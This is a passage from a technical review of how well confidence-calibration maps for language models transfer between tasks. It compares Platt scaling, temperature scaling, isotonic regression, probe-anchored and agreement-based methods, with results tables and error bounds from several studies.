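$$\mathrm{CE}\;\ge\;\big|\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}\big|-\big|\bar Q_{\text{new}}-\bar Q_{\text{old}}\big|.$$

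If accuracy falls from 0.64 to 0.40 but the average output also falls, from 0.64 to 0.59, the error is at least $0.24-0.05=0.19$.

A map can also fail when accuracy stays the same. In Afrin and Shihab's example, a map outputs 1/4 for half the answers and 3/4 for the other half, and both outputs match the actual accuracy on the old task. On the new task, the answers at 1/4 are right three quarters of the time and those at 3/4 are right one quarter of the time. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, so the bound is zero, yet every output is off by 1/2. Such a complete reversal is unlikely in practice. In a milder case, the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, so both groups are right half the time. Accuracy is still 50%, but every output is off by 1/4.

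### When a wrong map still helps

Suppose a model states an average confidence of $c$ on both tasks and is overconfident on both. A map with an adjustable level, such as Platt scaling, brings the average down to the old task's accuracy. If the new task is harder, this correction is too small but goes in the right direction, so it narrows the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If the new task is easier, the map may overshoot. It leaves a wider gap than the raw confidence did when

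$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}>\frac{c+\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}}{2}.$$

If a model states 95% confidence on average but is only 40% accurate on the task used to fit the map, the map lowers its average confidence to about 40%. If the model also averages 95% on a new task, the map moves its average confidence further from its accuracy whenever that accuracy exceeds 67.5%, the midpoint between 40% and 95%. This comparison considers only averages, but for a very overconfident model the average gap makes up most of the error.

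Shen's results for small models show how much the starting overconfidence matters. Each model below had nearly the same average stated confidence on ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), but very different accuracy. The estimates assume that a Platt map fitted on ARC-Challenge would have the same average output on both.

| Model | Accuracy, ARC | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | Raw ECE, TruthfulQA | Estimated minimum error with ARC map | ECE with TruthfulQA map |
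|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.31 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.25 | 0.067 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.19 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.13 | 0.071 |

On TruthfulQA, a map fitted on ARC could remove much of Gemma's error but almost none of the error of the larger Qwen model, which was close to calibrated on ARC. A map fitted on TruthfulQA itself did much better for all four models.

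Shen moved confidence thresholds between the tasks, but not Platt maps. For each of five models, Shen chose a threshold on ARC that kept errors among accepted answers at or below 20%, then used it on TruthfulQA. There, the error rate exceeded 20% for every model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold accepted 95.9% of answers, and 49.6% of those were wrong. Qwen2.5 14B came closest to the limit, with 21.3% wrong. Fewer than 20% of its ARC answers were wrong overall, so its threshold could accept nearly all of them, and it also accepted nearly all of its TruthfulQA answers.

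Shen then repeated the test after temperature scaling, with a separate temperature for each task. This lowered Gemma 3 12B's error rate from 32.6% to 20.9%, but Llama 3.1 8B's stayed near 50%. Llama's confidence scores separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA barely better than chance, so no threshold could have helped much.

The tasks also needed very different corrections. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best-fitting temperature was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, so a stated confidence of 95% stays at 95% on ARC but falls to 58% on TruthfulQA.

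### Transfers between eight kinds of task

Afrin and Shihab ran the largest direct test, using thirteen models as judges. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and gave a number from 0 to 1 for how correct that answer was. This number differs from a model's confidence in its own answer because the judge is given the reference answer.

The eight domains were mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, yes/no questions, summarization, code, common misconceptions and multi-step reasoning. Each had 40 questions. Afrin and Shihab fitted each map on 24 marked answers from the old domain and tested it on 24 from the new one. They used the remaining 16 answers from the new domain to fit maps for comparison.

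Eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters gave 448 transfers, one for each judge and ordered pair of domains. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. Repeating the first 448 with answers from a different small model brought the total to 1,176.

The table shows the average change in Brier score for the first eight judges, where negative numbers are improvements. The *harm rate* is the share of transfers in which the mapped confidence had a worse Brier score than the raw confidence.

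| Map | Marked answers used for fitting | Brier change | Harm rate | Brier change, repeat | Harm rate, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24, old domain | -0.147 | 13% | -0.143 | 8% |
| Platt scaling | 24, old domain | -0.052 | 34% | -0.058 | 24% |
| Beta calibration | 24, old domain | -0.046 | 34% | -0.051 | 25% |
| Isotonic regression | 24, old domain | -0.078 | 33% | -0.113 | 22% |
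| Temperature scaling | 168, all seven other domains | -0.163 | 17% | -0.152 | 9% |
| Temperature scaling | 16, new domain | -0.171 | 9% | -0.155 | 5% |
| Platt scaling | 16, new domain | -0.136 | 12% | -0.102 | 11% |

The raw confidences were so poor that improving on them doesn't mean much by itself. Their average Brier score was 0.414, while stating 50% for every answer would score 0.25. Transferred Platt scaling averaged 0.362 and transferred temperature scaling 0.267, both still worse than a constant 50%. Even temperature scaling fitted on the new domain's own answers reached only 0.243.

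Platt scaling fitted on another domain made stronger judges' Brier scores worse on average. The four newer judges had a raw score of 0.299. Transferred Platt scaling raised it by 0.018 on average and made the score worse in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the new domain lowered it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a raw score of 0.232. Transferred Platt scaling raised it by 0.052, while fitting on 16 answers from the new domain lowered it by the same amount and did not make it worse in any of the eight domains. These judges had less overconfidence to correct, so a correction of the wrong size was more likely to make their scores worse.

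The transfers provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse the same eight sets of 40 questions. The 95% interval for Platt scaling's average change runs from -0.149 to +0.005. Splitting the questions in ten ways gave averages between -0.060 and -0.019, and the main result is near the favorable end of that range. The labels for summaries and common misconceptions are also rough, since they depend on word overlap with a reference and, in borderline cases, on a small model's judgment.

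### Too few examples or the wrong task?

A map fitted on 24 answers can fail on a new task because it reflects chance variation in those answers, or because the new task is different. Both problems are present here, but the comparison with 16 new answers helps separate them.

Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.136 when fitted on 16 answers from the new domain, but by only 0.052 when fitted on 24 answers from a different domain, so a shortage of examples was probably not the main problem. With 24 answers from the new domain, it would probably have done at least as well as with 16, which means the change of domain reduced the improvement by about 0.084 or more. For temperature scaling, the same comparison gives a reduction of only 0.024.

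When both maps were fitted on the 16 new answers, Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.035 less than temperature scaling did. Temperature scaling is a special case of Platt scaling, so with plenty of data from the right task, Platt scaling should fit at least as well. Its smaller improvement suggests that 16 answers were too few to estimate the intercept reliably.

The two problems also make each other worse. In about a fifth of the Platt fits on old domains, the slope was almost zero, so the map gave nearly every answer the same confidence. Afrin and Shihab attribute this to domains where almost all or almost none of the 24 answers were correct. If all 24 were wrong, for example, the map would output a confidence of almost 0. That adds little error on the same domain if its true accuracy is about 5%, but on a domain with 60% accuracy it gives a Brier score of 0.60. Part of Platt scaling's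 poor result may come from the fitting, because Afrin and Shihab used plain outcomes of 0 and 1 as targets. Platt's softened targets would have kept the outputs in this example near 4%.

### Did the more flexible map transfer worse?

Isotonic regression transferred no worse than Platt scaling in this study, even though it can follow chance variation more closely. Its average improvement was slightly larger in both sets of 448 transfers, and its harm rate was about the same. It also improved log loss more in the main set, by 3.11 compared with 2.56. The intervals overlap widely, so this isn't good evidence that isotonic regression transfers better.

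Whether a map can learn the old task's accuracy seems to matter more. Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression all can, and they carry that accuracy to the new task. If a map gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, the old task's accuracy, and the new task's accuracy is 0.3, the expected Brier score is $0.3\times0.7+(0.9-0.3)^2=0.57$. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so if the confidences are useless, it can only pull them towards 50%, where the Brier score is 0.25 on any task. The missing intercept made temperature scaling fail on the least accurate models in Shen's same-task comparison, but it also limits the damage when the task changes. Even so, Khan and Misri found that temperature scaling increased the error on two of seven held-out datasets.

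Afrin and Shihab did not test histogram binning. The method outputs accuracies measured on the old task, so it should carry that task's accuracy level over to the new one, much as isotonic regression does.

### Why reweighting the old answers failed

*Importance weighting* tries to adapt a map without marking any answers from the new task. It gives more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones. If questions about dates make up 10% of the old task and 40% of the new one, each old question about dates counts four times as much in the fit. In general, a question $x$ gets the weight $w(x)=p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, and for any loss $\ell$,

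$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(x)\,\ell].$$

With the right weights on the old task's examples, minimizing the loss on them is the same as minimizing the loss on the new task. This requires that a given answer to a given question is equally likely to be correct in both tasks, and that every kind of question in the new task also occurs in the old one.

In practice, the weights have to be estimated. Afrin and Shihab trained a classifier to tell old questions from new ones by their words and short phrases. For a typical pair of domains, it separated the two sets perfectly (median AUROC 1.0), so none of the old questions looked like new ones and all of them got nearly equal weights. The effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, was 23.9 out of 24. Weighted Platt scaling therefore had the same average Brier score as ordinary Platt scaling, 0.362.

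The method did work on artificial data that met both requirements, where estimated weights reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did. The failure on real tasks therefore came from a lack of overlap in wording, although a different way of comparing questions might find some overlap.

Another correction assumes that only the proportion of correct answers changes between tasks, and estimates the new proportion from the scores of unmarked answers. On average, its Brier score was 0.023 worse than that of the raw confidence. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration from unmarked answers alone. Two new tasks could produce identical questions, answers and scores but have accuracies of 25% and 75%. Any method must return the same confidence for both, so it is wrong by at least 25 points on one.

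### Accuracy as a warning sign

In Afrin and Shihab's results, the difference in accuracy between the old and new tasks was a weak guide to whether to trust an existing map. Its correlation with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25 in the main set, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 in the repeat. The Brier score of the raw confidence on the 16 marked answers from the new domain was a more consistent guide.

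The bound on calibration error also gives a formal test for rejecting a map. The test allows for chance variation in the measured accuracies and average outputs of both tasks, and with 1,024 marked answers per task, these allowances total 0.33. It detected only 13% of the maps whose error exceeded 0.10.

A simpler check is to compare the map's average output with the model's accuracy on the new task. When the average output is 0.64 and accuracy is near 0.40, grading 50 answers is enough to detect the 24-point gap, because the measured accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points.

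### Three datasets where transfer helped

Yeh and colleagues report much better results. They fitted a Platt map on each of MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, then applied it to the other two datasets. Averaged over five models, ECE fell in all six transfers for all three confidence scores. It fell by 12% to 47% for linguistic confidence (how sure the answer sounds), 24% to 61% for token probability, and 30% to 62% for semantic uncertainty (the share of sampled answers that agree).

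These figures measure the effect of rewriting the answers as well as the effect of the map. After recalibration, a language model rewrote each answer with hedging phrases that matched the new confidence, and three other models rated how sure the rewritten answer sounded. The baseline was always how sure the original answer sounded, even when the map used token probabilities, so some of the improvement may come from replacing a poor score with a better one.

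One of the transfers may have increased the error. For linguistic confidence, the map from TruthfulQA reportedly reduced the error on MMLU by 22%, and the published figures imply a fall from 0.33 to 0.26. But in the same-task test, the original MMLU answers had an average error of only 0.21, which would make 0.26 an increase. The rule about averages also predicts harm here, because MMLU accuracy (72%) was closer to the average linguistic confidence on MMLU (78%) than to the accuracy on TruthfulQA (49%).

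Even so, the contrast with the judge study is smaller than it appears. Transferred Platt scaling also helped the first eight judges on average, and Afrin and Shihab saw the harm because they counted individual transfers. Yeh and colleagues' models were also overconfident on average on all three datasets, so each map corrected confidence in the right direction. Their calibration sets were much larger than 24 answers, and average accuracy ranged only from 49% to 72%.

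The choice of score probably mattered too:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Linguistic confidence | Token probability | Semantic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.719 | 0.784 | 0.936 | 0.891 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.564 | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.884 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.493 | 0.829 | 0.704 | 0.808 |

Token probability was lower on datasets with lower accuracy, and it exceeded accuracy by 21 to 27 points on all three. A map fitted on one dataset subtracts about that much, so it is roughly right on the others. Linguistic confidence was lowest on the dataset with the highest accuracy, and its overconfidence ranged from 7 to 34 points. It also had the smallest gains in all six transfers.

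### Token probabilities on easier and harder mathematics

Token probabilities don't always follow difficulty so well. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GSMHard, a version with larger numbers. Their score was the average probability of the tokens in the final answer, excluding the reasoning before it. The transferred errors below are the raw errors plus the published changes.

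| Model and test set | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Isotonic, same task | Isotonic, other task | Temperature, same task | Temperature, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.413 | 0.091 | 0.539 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSMHard | 70.1% | 0.298 | 0.077 | 0.264 | 0.131 | 0.244 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.355 | 0.080 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 93.8% | 0.062 | 0.019 | 0.304 | 0.044 | 0.051 |

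Maps transferred better from the easier task to the harder one. Those fitted on GSM8K reduced the error on GSMHard because they lowered confidence, though not by enough. Three of the four maps fitted on GSMHard lowered confidence too far on GSM8K, leaving a larger error than the raw scores had. The exception was temperature scaling for Qwen, whose fitted temperatures on the two tasks were fairly close, at 3.90 and 4.48.

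The calibration sets contained 7,473 answers for GSM8K and 919 for GSMHard, so a shortage of examples cannot explain these errors. Isotonic regression transferred better than temperature scaling in both directions for Llama and worse in both for Qwen.

Temperature scaling could overshoot here because it rescaled the logits of all possible tokens, which can push an answer's probability below 50%. Ma and colleagues also took the temperature fitted to Qwen on GSM8K and applied it to Llama on the same dataset, where Llama's own best temperature was 1.82. The ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.824. This is exactly Llama's accuracy, which means the map had reduced almost every confidence to nearly zero.

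### Marking a few answers from the new task

A small number of answers from the new task can restore much of the calibration lost in transfer. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, temperature scaling fitted on 16 such answers beat every transferred map. Ma and colleagues found substantial improvements for Llama 3.1 8B with 50 marked answers from the same dataset.

*Pinocchio* (2026) tests transfer across domains for a trained estimator that predicts whether a language model's answer is correct, rather than for a calibration map. Each run left one group of domains out of training and then tested the estimator on that group. The ECE over all the left-out groups was 0.271. With about 100 labeled answers from the new domain, Platt scaling reduced it to 0.050 and isotonic regression to 0.080. These values pool answers from different domains, so overconfidence in one may partly hide underconfidence in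 another.

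## Can separate maps or unmarked answers keep confidence calibrated across tasks?

Fitting a separate map for each kind of question helps when the same confidence corresponds to different accuracy across kinds. Unmarked answers from a new task can improve a map for that task. But neither method can guarantee calibration on the new task unless some assumption about that task holds.

### What a single map cannot see

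*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a calibrated model with completely predictable errors. The model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and 80% are correct. The other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, yet anyone who could recognise those answers would know they are all wrong.

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, and each answer has an 80% chance of being correct. Its expected Brier score is $0.8\times0.1^2+0.2\times0.9^2=0.17$. A map that changes 0.9 to 0.8 lowers this to 0.16. No map can lower it further, because a map must give the same output for answers with the same stated confidence, and 0.8 is the best single value.

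Dey and colleagues split the expected Brier score into three parts. Let $z$ stand for everything known about a question and its answer, including the raw score $s$. Let $m(z)$ be the probability that the answer is correct given all of that, and $q(s)$ the accuracy of all answers with score $s$. For a map $f$,

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[m(z)(1-m(z))\big]}_{\text{outcome noise}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(m(z)-q(s))^2\big]}_{\text{hidden by the score}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s)-q(s))^2\big]}_{\text{mapping error}}.$$

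A calibration map can reduce only the mapping error, which falls from 0.01 to 0 in the example. The other 0.16 of the error remains. If $z$ shows which answers mix up the units, this 0.16 comes from information missing from the score, and the outcome noise is zero. If nothing in $z$ shows this, the 0.16 is outcome noise.

Isotonic regression can add a further loss because its output cannot fall as the score rises. Suppose scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 are equally common and have accuracies of 0, 1 and 0.5. The best non-decreasing map outputs 0, 0.75 and 0.75, which adds $\frac23\times0.25^2\approx0.042$ to the Brier score. The loss is usually much smaller. In the earlier example of 100 answers, where isotonic regression merged the groups at 80% and 90%, the loss would be less than 0.001 even if the measured accuracies were exactly right.

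Information missing from the confidence score causes calibration errors when the mix of questions changes. If half the answers on a new task confuse minutes with hours, accuracy at a confidence of 0.8 falls to 50%, and the map is off by 30 points. Separate maps would output 0 for answers with this confusion and 1 for the others, and would stay correct for any mix.

Dey and colleagues also propose a test for groups that a map has missed. It checks whether the outcome minus the confidence is related to features of the question and answer. In the example, this difference averages zero overall, but -0.8 for the answers with the wrong units and +0.2 for the rest. The test can find only groups that differ in the chosen features, so a map that passes may still have missed others.

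### Isotonic maps for learned groups

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found such groups in language models' answers to factual questions. They took about 29,000 questions about birth years, company founders and composers from YAGO, a database of facts. Their two raw scores were the model's stated confidence and how well its answer agreed with further answers to the same question.

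With the agreement score, Mistral 7B looked well calibrated on birth years overall. But when Chen and colleagues grouped the people by nationality, they found that calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The models also tended to be more overconfident about obscure people than about famous ones.

Their remedy is to learn the groups and give each one its own map:

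1. Take the model's internal representation of each question, a long list of numbers from its top layer.
2. Train a decision tree on marked answers to divide the questions into eight groups, putting together questions with similar overconfidence or underconfidence.
3. Fit a separate isotonic regression in each group.
4. For a new question, use the tree to find its group and apply that group's map.

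The groups do not have to match nationality or any other category a person would choose. The method needs access to the model's internals, which rules out many commercial models.

Chen and colleagues used half the questions for fitting, about 5,000 per topic, and tested on the other half. Some of their published Brier scores exceed 1, so the scores appear to include the squared error twice, once for each outcome. The values below are half the published ones, to match the definition used so far.

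| Model, score and topic | Raw Brier score | One isotonic map | Eight isotonic maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, stated, composers | 0.642 | 0.171 | 0.133 |
| LLaMA 7B, agreement, composers | 0.293 | 0.170 | 0.135 |
| LLaMA 13B, agreement, birth years | 0.322 | 0.155 | 0.133 |
| Mistral 7B, stated, founders | 0.803 | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| Mistral 7B, agreement, birth years | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

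Eight separate maps gave a lower Brier score than one map in all 17 combinations of model, score and topic. But the median gain was only about 0.005, and a single map always achieved at least three quarters of the total improvement. Calibration within nationalities also improved but remained imperfect. On open-ended questions, such as those in TruthfulQA, the separate maps had no advantage.

In one case, LLaMA 7B on composers, the estimated loss from hidden groups rose from 0.023 for the raw score to 0.044 after one isotonic regression, but fell to 0.005 with eight. A single isotonic regression can increase this loss because it gives the same output to answers that had different scores.

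### How grouping divides the marked answers

Separate maps divide the calibration set among them. With 200 marked answers and eight groups, each map gets 25 on average. Fitting on an eighth of the answers doubles the error of isotonic regression on a smoothly rising curve and multiplies the random error of Platt scaling by $\sqrt8\approx2.8$.

A rough calculation shows when grouping is worthwhile. Each fitted parameter adds about $p(1-p)/n$ to the expected Brier score on new answers. Eight Platt maps have 16 parameters instead of two, so at an accuracy of 70% the extra cost is about

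$$\frac{14\times0.21}{n}.$$

This is 0.015 with 200 marked answers and 0.0006 with 5,000. A gain of 0.005, the median in Chen and colleagues' study, would therefore need about 600 marked answers to break even, and more if the same answers also had to determine the groups, as they did for the clustered Platt maps for code.

Even with 5,000 marked answers, using eight maps instead of one slightly increased the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, measured without regard to group, in 13 of Chen and colleagues' 17 combinations. The increase never exceeded 0.007, and the gain from separating the groups always outweighed it.

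Manggala and colleagues' *QA-Calibration* (2024) applies histogram binning within groups of questions, which requires estimating an accuracy for every bin in every group. Eight groups with five bins each require 40 estimates. If each accuracy is around 70%, measuring all 40 to within 5 points would take about 12,800 answers.

*Multicalibration* allows groups to overlap, so one marked answer can count towards several of them. It requires that for every group $G$ in a chosen collection and every output $p$,

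$$\Pr(Y=1\mid f=p,\;G)=p.$$

Multicalibration calibrates confidence within groups that can overlap. A history question written in French, for example, might belong to both a history group and a French-language group. A standard algorithm finds a group and a confidence level where confidence and accuracy differ by more than a set tolerance, shifts the confidence of those answers to match their accuracy, and repeats. If 10% of all answers are in one group with a confidence of 0.8, but only 60% of them are correct, the shift lowers the Brier score by $0.1\times0.2^2=0.004$. The Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the process eventually stops. With a small calibration set, however, many of the gaps it finds will be due to chance. Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to language models in 2024.

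According to Dey and colleagues, Melo and colleagues (2026) estimate how much hidden groups worsen a user's decisions, and use the estimates to decide when to pass a question to another model.

### Fitting a map to a probe's predictions

Dey and colleagues' own method uses unmarked answers from the new task. It relies on a *probe*, a small model trained to predict whether an answer is correct from the language model's internal state and token probabilities:

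1. Train the probe on marked answers from the old task.
2. Apply it to unmarked answers from the new task.
3. Fit an isotonic regression from the raw score to the probe's predictions, as if these were the outcomes.
4. Discard the probe. New answers need only their raw score and the map.

They call this Probe-Anchored Isotonic Calibration (PAIC). They tested it on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, using the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the raw score. The *difficulty* shift went from the two easiest levels of MATH to the third, the *task* shift from GSM8K to MATH, and the *subject* shift from general knowledge and history to science. Each fit used 500 marked questions from the old task, with eight answers per question, and PAIC also used 500 unmarked questions from the new one.

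These are the mean squared errors on the new task for five of the six combinations. "Group maps" is an adapted version of Chen and colleagues' method, and the last column shows isotonic regression fitted on 250 marked questions from the new task.

| Shift and model | Raw | Platt | Beta | Isotonic | Group maps | PAIC | Isotonic, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, Qwen | 0.229 | 0.209 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.195 |
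| Task, Llama | 0.247 | 0.238 | 0.237 | 0.238 | 0.247 | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| Task, Qwen | 0.176 | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.185 | 0.184 | 0.165 | 0.160 |
| Subject, Llama | 0.325 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| Subject, Qwen | 0.253 | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.116 | 0.113 |

PAIC had a lower error than every map fitted on the old task in all six combinations, and its error was close to that of isotonic regression fitted on marked answers from the new task. Every map fitted on GSM8K increased Qwen's error on MATH, while PAIC reduced it. Group maps did better than a single isotonic regression in four of the six combinations, but never as well as PAIC. Knowing a question's group helps little if accuracy within the group also changes between tasks.

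Most of PAIC's advantage came from using the new task's questions. When Dey and colleagues fitted the isotonic regression to the same probe's predictions on old questions, the error was higher in all 18 comparisons. The type of map mattered much less. When they fitted beta calibration to the probe's predictions on the new task, with the same squared-error objective, the average error was only 0.0001 to 0.0014 higher than PAIC's. PAIC also beat importance weighting in 15 of 18 comparisons.

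A probe can be inaccurate and still produce a good map, as long as its errors cancel out at each score. Dey and colleagues showed this with artificial data and three probes that had the same squared error. Two were too high for some answers and too low for others with the same score, and their maps were almost perfect with 2,000 calibration examples. The third was always 8 points too high, which added $0.08^2=0.0064$ to the map's Brier score regardless of the number of examples.

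### Where the probe's map falls short

The probe itself did better than PAIC in all six combinations. For Qwen on the subject shift, the probe's error was 0.074, compared with 0.116 for PAIC. PAIC is therefore useful mainly when the probe's inputs are unavailable or impractical to obtain for every new answer.

The extra computation may be small, however. In another experiment on harder MATH problems, Qwen checked each answer in a second pass, which replaced the probe. PAIC reduced the Brier score from 0.213 to 0.197, but ordinary Platt scaling fitted on the easier problems reached 0.196. Using the recalibrated check directly gave 0.155. In a small timing test, the second pass took only 0.4% as long as generating the answer and its original confidence.

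PAIC also did slightly worse than ordinary isotonic regression when only the presentation of a problem changed. Dey and colleagues renamed objects, reordered facts or added irrelevant details, but kept the answers the same. An isotonic regression fitted on marked answers to the original versions had Brier scores of 0.248 for Llama and 0.242 for Qwen. PAIC, fitted on unmarked answers to altered versions, scored 0.251 and 0.247.

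More marked answers from the old task can make PAIC worse. With a simple linear probe, increasing the number of marked GSM8K questions from 500 to 1,000 raised Llama's error on MATH from 0.235 to 0.249, slightly above the raw score's 0.247. A probe made of decision trees did not have this problem, but a user without marked answers from the new task could not reliably tell which probe to choose.

A small change to a map can also have a large effect on decisions. In a test with a trained confidence score for Qwen, an application accepted answers with confidence of at least 0.9. Refitting PAIC on harder problems lowered its highest output from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero, although the Brier score barely changed.

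### Using agreement between two answers

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use no marked answers. They have a model answer each calibration question twice and record 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. They then fit an isotonic regression from the raw score of one answer to these outcomes.

Two answers say little about any single question. If a model would repeat an answer 70% of the time, one further attempt gives only a 1 or a 0. But the average over many questions with similar scores estimates how often the model repeats such answers. Writing $B$ for the agreement, $S$ for the true chance of agreement and $U$ for the raw score,

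$$\mathbb{E}[B\mid U]=\mathbb{E}[S\mid U].$$

After fitting, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on two mathematics datasets and six of those models on three factual datasets. They fitted each map using 400 unmarked questions. The first score in the table is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a response. The *learned score* comes from a logistic regression that predicts agreement from the model's internal state, followed by isotonic regression on separate questions. The table shows average ECEs when the calibration questions came from the same dataset as the test questions and when they came from other languages or datasets.

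| Confidence | Same, maths | Same, factual | New languages | New maths dataset | New factual dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, raw | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, after isotonic regression | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, after isotonic regression | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

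On the same dataset, isotonic regression removed most of the error in the token probabilities without any marked answers. It did significantly better than Platt scaling, temperature scaling or histogram binning fitted to the same agreement data. For the learned score, it was about as good as the two scaling methods and better than histogram binning.

Transferring maps between the mathematics datasets made token probabilities less well calibrated, raising the average ECE from 0.101 to 0.140. The learned score transferred better, but on these datasets it was only slightly better than the raw token probabilities. A user with unmarked questions from the new task can avoid transferring a map by having the model answer each question twice and fitting a new one.

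The main weakness is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer. On the factual questions, even agreement with 100 further answers had an ECE of 0.144, so estimating agreement more precisely would not have solved the problem. If $C$ is the final confidence and $Y$ is correctness, the error at each confidence satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[Y\mid C]-C\big|\le\big|\mathbb{E}[S\mid C]-C\big|+\big|\mathbb{E}[Y-S\mid C]\big|.$$

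More calibration questions reduce the first term on the right. The second is the gap between agreement and correctness, which unmarked answers cannot measure.

Zollo and colleagues also prove that the first term, averaged over new answers, shrinks as the calibration set grows. Their proof relies on a 2026 theorem by Rossellini and colleagues, which bounds the calibration error of isotonic regression for any finite number of yes-or-no outcomes. The bound is proportional to $n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\ln n}$, so halving it takes more than 64 times as many questions. The bound is too loose to be useful with 400 questions, and it no longer applies if the task changes.

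### Why unmarked answers cannot guarantee calibration

Afrin and Shihab prove that unmarked answers alone cannot guarantee calibration, and Dey and colleagues show a similar limit for methods that use a probe. Two new tasks can look the same to the probe even if, at one score, accuracy is 10 points above the probe's prediction on one task and 10 points below it on the other. Any map fitted without marked answers then adds at least $0.1^2=0.01$ to the Brier score on at least one of the tasks.

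Every method that uses no marks from the new task therefore depends on an assumption. PAIC assumes that the probe's errors cancel out at each score on the new task. Fitting to agreement assumes that a model repeats its answers about as often as they are correct. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) describes a way to predict a group's calibration curve from unmarked questions, which can work only if the new group resembles groups whose accuracy is already known.

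### Testing a new map before adopting it

A few hundred marked answers from the new task can show whether a map improves on the raw score there. Dey and colleagues designed a test that limits the risk of adopting a map that is no better. For each marked question $j$, let $D_j$ be the squared error with the new confidence minus the squared error with the old one, averaged over the answers to that question. A negative $D_j$ means the new confidence had the lower error on that question. If the map never changes a confidence by more than $\delta$, $D_j$ lies between $-b$ and $b$, where $b=\delta(2-\delta)$.

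The test works like a series of bets that the new map is better. It starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each question by

$$1-\lambda\frac{D_j}{b},$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the map is no better than the raw score, the money cannot grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 units by the end is at most 5%. A user who adopts the map only at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of adopting one that doesn't help. With five candidate maps, the threshold rises to 100 units. Dey and colleagues average the results of five bet sizes, which they fix in advance.

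For the map that changes 0.9 to 0.8, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.19. With $\lambda=0.5$ and one answer per question, each correct answer multiplies the money by 0.92 and each wrong one by 1.45. If 80% of answers are correct, the money grows by about 0.8% per question. When the results for the five bet sizes are averaged, a typical run would reach 20 units after nearly 500 marked answers. Confirming even this 0.01 improvement in the Brier score takes far more marked answers than the 50 that can reveal a 24-point gap in average confidence.

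Dey and colleagues replayed the test 47,400 times on stored answers, with different selections of questions. It adopted a real improvement in 43% of the replays, compared with 15% for an older test with the same error limit. The rate was 67% with 250 marked questions and 79% with 500. They found no harmful adoptions on separate test questions.

In 99% of these adoptions, the selected predictor used the richer inputs directly instead of mapping the raw score. Only 125 of the 20,356 adoptions selected a PAIC map, although at least one PAIC map passed the test in a third of all replays. In another 117,000 replays, where the raw score was already well calibrated, the test never adopted a change. The possible gains from a new map were below 0.001, and only 25 to 100 marked questions were available to detect them.
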